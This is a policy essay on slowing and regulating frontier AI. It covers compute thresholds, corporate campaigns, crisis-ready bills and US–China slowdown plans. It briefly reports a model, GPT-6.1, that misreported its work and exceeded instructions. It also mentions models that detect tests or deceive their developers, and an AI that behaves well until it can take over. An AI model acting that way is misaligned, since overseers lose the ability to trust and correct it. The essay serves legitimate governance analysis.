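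OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold GPT-6.1. Businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so another break-in could have cost it far more than a late release. Withholding the model also cost OpenAI fairly little because customers could already buy GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it went without a new flagship model for only a few weeks.

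OpenAI most likely based its decision on the test results, which it could act on without too much harm to its business. The tests were probably strict because of the summer's break-ins. Advocates probably had some influence through the staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause. The decision is good evidence that a frontier company will withhold a model that misbehaves in ways its customers would notice. It is weaker evidence about a model that is dangerous but pleasant to use, or one that OpenAI needs to catch up with a rival.

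OpenAI itself does not want to rely on companies acting alone. On the day it shelved the model, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It later proposed limits that would also apply to its rivals, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a company would pass it.

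### Lessons from farm animal campaigns

Animal advocates have had more success with corporate campaigns than almost anyone else. Their best-known demand is that food companies stop buying eggs from caged hens. A group such as The Humane League first asks a company privately for a pledge with a deadline. If the company refuses, the group organises protests, advertisements and complaints aimed at that one brand, and stops as soon as the company signs. McDonald's pledged in September 2015 to use only cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years, and many of its competitors soon did the same. Campaigners have since won more than 2,000 such pledges worldwide.

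Companies have kept most of the cage-free pledges that have fallen due. The Open Wing Alliance, which campaigns for the pledges and tracks them, reported in 2023 that companies had met 89% of those due by the end of 2022. McDonald's met its US pledge almost two years early. But the coalition has an interest in reporting a high figure, and some of the hardest American pledges were not due until 2025. By then Kroger, a large supermarket chain, had replaced its full pledge with a goal of about 70% by 2030. Still, the share of American hens living outside cages rose from under a tenth in 2015 to about 40% in 2024, helped by laws in several states.

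Advocates would be delighted if AI companies kept 89% of their safety promises, but the method used in cage-free egg campaigns depends on conditions that mostly don't hold for frontier AI. Eggs are a small part of what McDonald's buys, and cage-free eggs cost only somewhat more. Training more capable models, by contrast, is central to OpenAI's business, so a demand to stop asks for much more. AI companies also fear losing the market for good if they act before their competitors, a risk that a restaurant chain doesn't face when it switches to cage-free eggs early.

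Cage-free campaigners had hundreds of food companies to target, so they could start with the ones most worried about their reputation and use each success to press the next company. There are only a few frontier AI companies, and the most reluctant one may set the pace for the rest. Auditors can see whether a barn has cages, but it is much harder to establish whether a model would deceive its developers. The cage-free pledges also often gave companies five or ten years to comply. An advocate who expects dangerous AI by 2030 cannot offer that much time, and complying within months would cost a company much more.

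The method should work better for demands that don't require changing the main product, such as publishing safety tests on the day of release, protecting whistleblowers or giving outside testers more access. Campaigners could also press the banks, retailers and hospitals that buy AI, since for them it is closer to one input among many, as eggs are for McDonald's. Those customers could refuse to buy from developers that fail outside audits, and they would lose little as long as at least one good supplier passed. That might change how developers test and sell their models within a year or two, but it would do much less to restrain a developer that no longer needs those customers because investors are paying for its research, or one that keeps its most dangerous model for internal use.

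## Can rules be prepared before they are needed?

Policy takes years partly because of work that someone could do in advance, such as hiring specialists, agreeing on definitions and writing legal text. Several strategies are designed for slow politics: they involve finishing this work early, so that little remains to do once politicians want to act.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and use the time to become able to regulate it well. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. They make four assumptions:

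1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Institutions that can provide this oversight take years to build.

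Winter and Bullock's web preview of the essay lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The full essay omits this assumption, which makes the rest easier for a pessimist to accept. But the essay still relies on a rule of thumb that new technologies usually do more good than harm.

The proposal is radical mainly in how much governments would spend on it. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure, because even a small chance of making the transition go better would be worth far more. They are much less willing to harm innovation, so most of their measures require little of companies.

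Winter and Bullock would first have companies publish what they can safely disclose and report more sensitive details, such as the results of internal safety tests, to a government office. They would later add audits to check what companies report. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

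They also want legal protection for staff who warn the government of a serious danger, even if their employer has broken no law. For example, a company could probably have legally released a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview without warning anyone. The new protection in California's SB-53 covers only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people.

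Winter and Bullock would let agencies define which models a law covers, since an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can pass a bill. The $100 million training-cost threshold in California's SB-1047 would have quickly become outdated. Months after the governor vetoed the bill, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but changing the threshold would still have required a new law.

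Governments also need people who can test models. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, CAISI. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish CAISI in law, with more money and a wider role. They also suggest a reserve of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency.

They oppose leaving AI to the market because a government that prepares only once the danger is obvious will probably act late and badly. It might also impose harsher rules than a well-informed government would, so companies also benefit from a competent government. They oppose early restriction because governments are poor at predicting technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. Bad rules are hard to remove, and authoritarian states might continue AI research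 that democracies had restricted.

Their fourth assumption is a problem for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. If building a competent regulator takes three or four years, a government that starts in 2026 won't have one ready for dangerous AI in 2028. Some parts of the plan, such as a whistleblower law or a reporting duty, are faster because they need few staff.

A libertarian might fear that a government given a new power will look for reasons to use it, an objection that Bullock (2026) raises himself in a shorter article. People who worry about catastrophe have more reason to fear that the power will go unused, because officials would still have to confront rich companies on disputed evidence, perhaps against the president's wishes. One reader of Bullock's article thinks that deciding when to use the power is harder than creating it. Another points to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling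 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build independent expertise there.

Winter and Bullock also leave out new emergency powers, because governments can abuse them. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government seemed to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish a company over a contract. Their caution is reasonable, but a regulator set up under their plan could discover that a model was dangerous and still have to ask the legislature for the power to stop it, which is often the slowest step.

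The European Union has given its regulator such powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to use these powers on any particular model, and with so few staff it will have to choose its cases carefully.

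### Trigger rules

One answer to the problem of idle powers is a trigger rule, in which legislators decide in advance what must happen once a stated condition is met. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Companies' safety frameworks use the same idea, called "if-then commitments". *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a commitment sets out who will act and how, so nobody has to predict when. This could help people who disagree about how soon the condition will be met to agree on a rule, since someone who thinks it is decades away gives up little by accepting the rule now.

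Writing a trigger rule takes four decisions. The EU's rule for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" is a real example:

1. **Choose a measure.** The EU uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.
2. **Set a threshold.** Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk.
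3. **Fix the response.** The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.
4. **Name who decides.** The Commission classifies the model, and hears the developer's case if it argues that the model is an exception.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describe two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the size of the model. A common version of the size method multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. An invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes out just above the threshold:

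6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

All the duties therefore apply. A year later, another developer trains a model with 40 billion parameters on the same amount of text. Its training compute is 2.4 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply.

For hard problems, however, this second developer has the model write 100 long answers and keeps the best one. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so 100 answers of 10,000 tokens each take about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations. A million such problems would take about 3% as much computation as the training did, and none of it counts under the rule. If the extra answers make the small model as good as the large one at planning cyberattacks, the two are equally dangerous, but only the first developer has to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the small model by other criteria,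 but that would not happen automatically.

### How compute thresholds go out of date

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a similar illustration, in which a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in one kind of model needs only 10²⁴ in another that reasons for longer or samples many answers. The paper compares threshold rules in the EU, the United States and Britain, and finds that none imposes duties based on the computation used to run a model. Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models use more computation when they answer.

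Ranking models by training compute can also be misleading. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on the later stages of training, which let it improve on GPT-4.5 with less compute overall. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute again, so training compute is still somewhat informative.

The EU's threshold also catches models that are no longer exceptional. It dates from 2023, and tens of models were likely to pass it within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The technology lobby group CCIA has complained that EU reforms failed to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). Raising it would spare ordinary models but also exempt more small models that become dangerous when run for longer. Regulators can't fix both problems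 by changing the number, because the measure itself is partly at fault.

Rules could instead rely on direct tests of capability that specify how much computation a model may use at run time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes extra safeguards for any model that can complete a particular simulated attack on a company network at least once, with a budget of 100 million tokens. Two models released in April 2026 show what a common rule might change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and because OpenAI rated its cyber abilities "High", the company added safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Anthropic limited access to the model, but its framework had no cyber threshold and so did not require this.

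Capability tests also go out of date, as METR's did when the best models became too capable for its tasks. Another option is to monitor, verify or restrict models while they are running, for example by reading their written reasoning for signs of trouble. Ansari reviews twenty such methods. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

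A planned response can be weaker than it appears. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's promise to halt development if a model reaches a critical level of capability before the company has specified suitable safeguards. The company would only have to specify the safeguards, not prove that they work. The halt would also come only after the model reached that level, when it may already be dangerous inside the company.

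People may also disagree about whether a model has crossed the line. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disagreements can block action, as they have in climate negotiations, and that outsiders have no reliable way to check companies' thresholds. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring a company to apply the safeguards after an unclear test result until an independent examiner clears the model.

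Somebody must also be able to carry out the response. Mengesha and colleagues tested a way to find gaps in this ability by listing varied crises and asking what a government would need to be able to do in each. In some scenarios where people lose control of AI, up to 12 of the 13 abilities they rated had no substitute, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. They regard these results as provisional because they rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice. But they have good reason to consider many scenarios. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

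### Laws that can change

Legislators who expect a law to become outdated can give someone else the power to update parts of it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, or six if either asks for an extension, which is far quicker than passing a new law.

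The weakness of this delegated power is that the Commission judges when a change is necessary. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to revising it. Erben and colleagues had proposed regular review periods in their study for the Commission. A compulsory review date would at least make officials explain why they were leaving the threshold unchanged.

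A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It might reassure people who fear that an early AI law will lock in the wrong approach, but a useful law can expire because the legislature fails to act. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats. Although it had broad support, it lapsed on 30 September 2025 while Congress was deadlocked over government funding. Congress revived it in November, but only until the end of January. If an AI law had a sunset clause, its opponents could get rid of it just by preventing a vote on renewal.

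Governments can also license private bodies to regulate AI. These bodies can offer higher salaries than a government agency and revise their standards without waiting for a legislature. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting AI companies opt in to oversight by government-certified private regulators. Two of the bills before Congress would also rely on independent bodies to verify models.

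Europe has regulated medical devices in a similar way for decades. A manufacturer chooses and pays a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has authorised to certify products. One notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French company PIP, which made breast implants for hundreds of thousands of women. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it, but it had announced its visits in advance and had mainly checked PIP's procedures, not the implants.

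An AI company that chooses its own examiner has the same incentive as an implant maker to choose a lenient one, and a model that can detect tests may be harder to inspect than an implant. Winter and Bullock support the basic idea of private regulators, but point out that the leading proposals all need a competent government office to license them and remove bad ones. Private regulators might let a government employ fewer specialists, but it would still need some.

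### Bills that wait for a crisis

Other advocates expect to win little until something frightening happens, and want a bill ready for that day. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, explains why this can work. It describes three largely independent streams: people notice problems, specialists develop policies, and the political mood changes. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens briefly. Specialists who already have a proposal can then present it as the solution, while those who only start writing then may miss their chance.

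Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies what opens these windows by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The public and officials learn of these focusing events at almost the same time, so officials can't easily play them down. Birkland found that an event's effect on policy depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use it. Whittlestone applies this thinking to AI and suggests drafting blueprints now for regulation that isn't politically possible yet. She also recommends proposals that governments have other reasons to want, such as preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks on essential services.

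The USA PATRIOT Act is the best-known example of a prepared text passing quickly. About a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department had a draft for Congress. Many of its surveillance provisions were old requests that Congress had turned down. The Senate passed the final bill 98 to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks.

The hurry caused lasting problems. A House committee had unanimously approved a more cautious version, but House leaders replaced it with another shortly before the vote, so few members could have read what they were voting on. Officials later used one section of the Act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise this. Sixteen provisions were set to expire, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

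Advocates can reduce these dangers by publishing their draft early, so that critics can find the mistakes while there is still time to fix them. They would also have to keep revising it, because a bill with a compute threshold from 2024 could be out of date by the time it was needed. Publishing it warns opponents what to expect, but a bill that has survived public criticism should be easier to defend in a crisis.

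Kingdon's theory sets no length for a policy window, and the cases vary a great deal. The US Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989, although Congress had been debating similar bills for more than a decade. In autumn 2026, alarm about AI led to a voluntary accord within three weeks and detailed bills within three months, but no statute. So even with a text ready, advocates may need later incidents or a persistent campaign to keep attention until the final vote.

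The attention that follows a disaster may also help opponents of strict regulation. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found that US state legislatures introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting. In Republican-controlled legislatures, however, mass shootings led to more laws that loosened gun restrictions. After an AI disaster, companies could argue that only they have the expertise to prevent another one, and offer a bill that replaces strict state laws with weak federal rules.

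This strategy depends on a disaster that is bad enough to change minds but leaves people able to respond. Such a disaster is plausible for hacking, where smaller attacks will probably come before larger ones. It is much less certain for loss of control, because an AI system capable of taking over might have good reason to behave well until it could succeed. Advocates who expect loss of control need at least some rules to take effect before any crisis.

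### Could AI speed up government?

Governments could use AI to draft laws, analyse proposals and supervise companies. The clearest results so far are in sorting large amounts of text. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. Later that year, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. These figures come from the government that built the tool, but the saving would be large even on a much less favourable estimate.

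Trials of general office assistants have been less convincing. About 20,000 British officials tried Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024 and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive.

Policy analysis is difficult for a different reason, which is that the answers depend on values. Carvão and colleagues say that many policymakers already use commercial chatbots to interpret and even score AI bills, and warn that the results vary with the model and the wording of the request. Their own tool uses criteria that users can inspect to score how much a bill emphasises each of five themes, such as safety, civil rights and antitrust. It does not predict whether the bill would work.

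Faster drafting would shorten the lead time only a little, because most of the delay comes from negotiation, votes and waiting for a place on the agenda. Suppose a law takes 36 months, including six for drafting and analysis. If AI made that work ten times faster, the total would fall to 30.6 months, a saving of 15%. AI could also lengthen the other stages, since lobbyists can use the same tools to produce more amendments and longer submissions.

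Oversight is more promising because the main shortage there is expert labour. A unit of 36 people can't read everything AI companies send it, but AI agents could search the reports for inconsistencies and pass the worst cases to staff. The regulator might then depend on models made by the companies it supervises, and a model could miss the same faults its developer missed. Such mistakes would be easier to catch if the regulator used models from rival companies and tested them with planted errors.

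## Should governments slow AI down?

Faster campaigns and rules written in advance both shorten the time policy needs. Governments could instead slow AI development until policy catches up, which would help every slow tactic. But advocates would first have to persuade governments to adopt a slowdown, and the most complete version, an agreement between the United States and China, could take years.

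### Did people dismiss the idea too early?

For a long time, most people who feared AI did not pursue slowing it down. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, describes a double standard among the people around her. They had spent more than a decade on the immensely ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet they thought it delusional to try to stop others building a dangerous one. Grace accepts that slowing AI would be hard but doubts that it would be much harder than the technical work.

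She also criticises the habit of treating limited forces as if they had no limit. People assume that delaying AI is pointless if nobody can stop it forever, and that a rule is worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects.

Grace's main evidence is that countries often hold back valuable technologies, including human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering. Some useful inventions also go undeveloped for years without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people think. That was easier to believe about AI in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, whereas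 penicillin had no comparable funding in the 1930s.

One item on Grace's list shows that caution can do harm. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If a vaccine would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the 30-year delay led to about 1.5 million deaths.

Grace claimed in November 2026 that too little regulation of AI would do far more harm than too much. The vaccine example does not refute this. Its 1.5 million deaths are roughly the expected toll of a 1-in-5,000 chance of killing everyone alive, and most people who worry about extinction think the chance is much higher. But delaying AI could also do far more harm than delaying one vaccine.

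### What capability restraint involves

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives the most careful assessment of a slowdown. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. He thinks people need three things to build advanced AI safely: progress in safety research, the ability to judge how dangerous the next step would be, and what he calls "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it.

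A single company or country can slow down on its own, either by using up its lead over rivals or by dropping out of the race. Under collective restraint, several developers slow down together because of regulation, a treaty or pressure from a stronger country. This can also restrain rivals that would keep going if only one company slowed down, but somebody has to enforce it.

Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country, though less so than about restraint between countries. A company would have to present a safety case to an independent regulator, much as aircraft makers do now. The regulator could read the company's secrets without passing them to competitors and would never control the AI.

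This model is much harder to use between countries. If American developers had to explain their methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would assume the methods would reach the Chinese government. An agreement could avoid this problem by forbidding all further progress, but Carlsmith thinks a ban with no way to approve safe systems would be harder to win and sustain. He suggests a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous AI for a few years, perhaps longer, but he is much less hopeful about decades.

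### Which levers could governments use?

Restricting computer chips is the best way for governments to slow AI down because chips are expensive, physical and hard to make. Only a few companies design or manufacture the most advanced ones. In May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so the American government could restrict most of them on its own.

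A government could also license the development of powerful models, or limit how fast their capabilities grow, as the draft SAFE AI Act would allow. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a gradual version of such a limit, in which governments would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and tax the use of models above a certain level of capability. The reasoning is that one long pause may end before the most dangerous stage, whereas governments could tighten an adjustable limit when that stage arrives.

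| Lever | How soon it could act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control order against one company | Days, as in June 2026 | Officials can drop it just as fast, and other developers carry on |
| Inspection of chips and data centres | One to two years to finish the monitoring technology | Chips abroad are out of reach without other governments' consent |
| Licensing, or a limit on capability growth | 18 months after a law passes, if it follows the SAFE AI draft's timetable | No such law has passed, and it would not bind developers abroad |
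| International agreement with verification | Three to four years, if it matched the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency | The United States and China both have to want it |

The International Atomic Energy Agency is an encouraging comparison. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it was established in July 1957, in the middle of the Cold War. But countries took more than another decade to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency much of its present inspection work.

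These levers may also weaken while governments wait. *The Closing Window* (2026) identifies three likely ways states could lose the ability to restrain AI: the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. A government can inspect a data centre, but it has no practical way to recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, it is written as a story, but it covers the next 14 years and describes what the group thinks should happen. Its main path, Plan A, requires the United States and China to reach an agreement by 2029. In the story, that agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

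In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the agreement could work between governments that expect each other to cheat:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, and their inspectors watch the factories.
2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records lead to many of the others. The project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
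3. They move all these chips to licensed data centres, where each side can monitor what the other is doing.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it for both countries at the same time.

Companies would keep building and selling AI below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They would hold these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

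The plan has limited time to work, partly because of the missing 1.5% of chips. Alexander reports the project's estimate that a secret programme using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A simpler calculation gives much less time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. A programme with 1.5% of a leader's computing power would need about six halvings to match the level at which the leader stopped. That would take about four years, with a range of two and a half to seven.

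Catching up with a leader that has stopped advancing is easier than gaining a decisive advantage. Algorithms would also probably improve more slowly during a slowdown, since researchers need computing power for experiments. But the project's longer estimate depends heavily on governments restraining research that they cannot easily see.

Commenters on this problem under the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about secrecy. One wanted to restrict publication of new methods because most progress in AI has come from researchers sharing ideas. Another replied that if the American and Chinese governments both learned of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret. The plan favours openness so that outsiders can check how companies train their models, even though openness also helps anyone who is cheating.

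The essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that the scenario's own authors give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is the same every year, an agreement made in 2029 has about an even chance of lasting until 2040.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains how to monitor computing power but not how the two countries would make decisions. They would need a procedure for resolving disputes about raising the ceiling, such as when one government considers a system safe and the other does not.

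Timing is also a problem. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election and the winner makes the agreement. But by November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, it may be too late to slow AI down by 2029, unless governments have already used some of the faster levers.

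### How much risk would it remove?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has estimated the chance that AI takes over under different levels of effort to prevent it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports his estimates as about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A. Plan D is close to today's situation, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

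Greenblatt, who also worked on *AI 2040*, later estimated the risk under Plan A at about 19%, which lowers the estimated reduction from 38 percentage points to 26. Reducing the risk to the original estimate of 7% would require a nearly ideal version of the plan.

These are one person's judgements, though he has a good record and came second of 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest. Others at the companies have made similar guesses. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the staff letter of July 2026, as putting the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at around 40%.

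The revised figures also help estimate the value of a campaign. If a campaign raised the chance of Plan A by five percentage points, and the world would otherwise follow Plan D, takeover risk would fall by 1.3 points (5% of the 26-point difference between the plans). That would be an extraordinary achievement for any campaign, even though Plan A would probably still not happen.

Some people think Plan A is too weak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts dangerous progress but leaves people free to use today's safe applications. The coalition would limit the size of training runs and the most dangerous kinds of research. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nate Soares, who also works there,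 doubts that people working with AI on safety would get the right answers, but thinks trying Plan A might produce enough evidence to convince leaders to shut development down.

The AI Futures Project calls a full shutdown Plan S and concedes it "might even be better than Plan A." The group prefers Plan A because it expects that a shutdown would be less stable and that governments would be harder to persuade.

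### Would rivals carry on?

The usual objection is that if one country slows down, another will overtake it. People who make this argument often assume that each country gains by rushing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith shows that this need not be true if building superintelligence is dangerous for whoever does it.

In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the future is a compromise between what the two countries want. To compare the options, let extinction be worth 0, a future shaped by your own country 100, one shaped by the rival 50, and the compromise 75. If both rush, assume that each has an even chance of finishing first. Your country can then expect:

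| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 90% × 75 = 67.5 | 40% × 50 = 20 |
| Your country rushes | 50% × 100 = 50 | Average of 50 and 20 = 35 |

Each country does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is slowing AI down or rushing. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Trust matters a great deal in it, because a country that expects its rival to rush will rush too.

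The result depends on how bad each government thinks the other's victory would be. If a government values a future shaped by its rival at less than about 11, rushing is the better choice even when the rival holds back. An American president who thinks Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as extinction will want to race whatever China does. Carlsmith notes that the same is true of a president who does not believe in the danger.

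Supporters of Plan A think China has good reason to agree, because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position, and because its leaders may fear social disruption as much as American leaders do. Critics quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubt that any deal would satisfy both countries, because China would insist on equality and the United States on keeping its lead. Mowshowitz, who wrote that review, agrees that finding terms would be difficult but notes that many agreements looked impossible until governments had a strong enough reason to sign them.

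The US and Chinese governments have agreed on very little so far. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy says it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on that agreement with official talks about military AI. It also warns that the two countries disagree about the role of the United Nations and about which values AI rules should reflect.

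The United States could act without waiting for a treaty. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the country should regulate at home first, and that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The second claim is plausible to the extent that Chinese companies learn from American models, but slowing American companies would also give China time to catch up.

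### Would a pause ever end?

Some opponents fear that governments would introduce a short pause and never lift it. People would blame officials for a disaster that followed the end of the pause, but few would notice the cures that a longer pause had kept AI from finding. Human cloning is a precedent, since many countries have banned it for decades and show little sign of allowing it.

A temporary ban could do damage if people expected it to be permanent. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) considers a two-year pause that starts in 2028 and limits data centres to roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Investors in this scenario expect development to resume but doubt it will do so at full speed, so they would have less reason to pay for data centres whose profits depend on much better models. AI companies could still sell the AI they already had, so the loss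 would depend on how much of their value came from future progress.

A fixed end date would reassure investors, but it could end the pause before anyone had made the next step safe. Carlsmith prefers a series of checks that let developers proceed whenever they meet a safety standard. He criticises advocates who want something close to proof of safety before lifting restrictions, because the world faces other dangers while it waits. Plan A's rising ceiling serves a similar purpose and gives companies and the public a reason to support the agreement.

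### What would people do with the time?

In a Palladium essay rejecting the doomers' strategy, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that nobody has explained how delay would lead to more care. He thinks American institutions are becoming less competent. If so, postponing superintelligence from 2027 to 2032 would leave the decisions to a worse government.

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok, quoted by Mowshowitz, makes a more specific objection. He asks what researchers who paused in 2023 could have learned about making Mythos safe, since researchers have made much of their progress by studying newer models.

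Plan A would let companies build AI up to the level of top human experts before stopping, so that researchers could study capable systems and use them as assistants. The delay would lead to more care because researchers would use it for safety research. Landau-Taylor is right that time alone achieves little, and a pause without money, researchers and computing power for safety research could easily waste that time.

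He also predicts that a government convinced of AI's importance would take it over for military purposes, as it has with other powerful technologies. He adds that earlier warnings about superintelligence helped inspire OpenAI and attract early investors to DeepMind. This is a serious objection to lobbying on the subject, and events in 2026 partly support it. Security officials became much more interested in controlling frontier AI after seeing how well Mythos could hack. But they were reacting to the model's abilities, which advocates could not have hidden by staying quiet. Advocates may still influence whether governments respond with safety rules or a secret weapons project.

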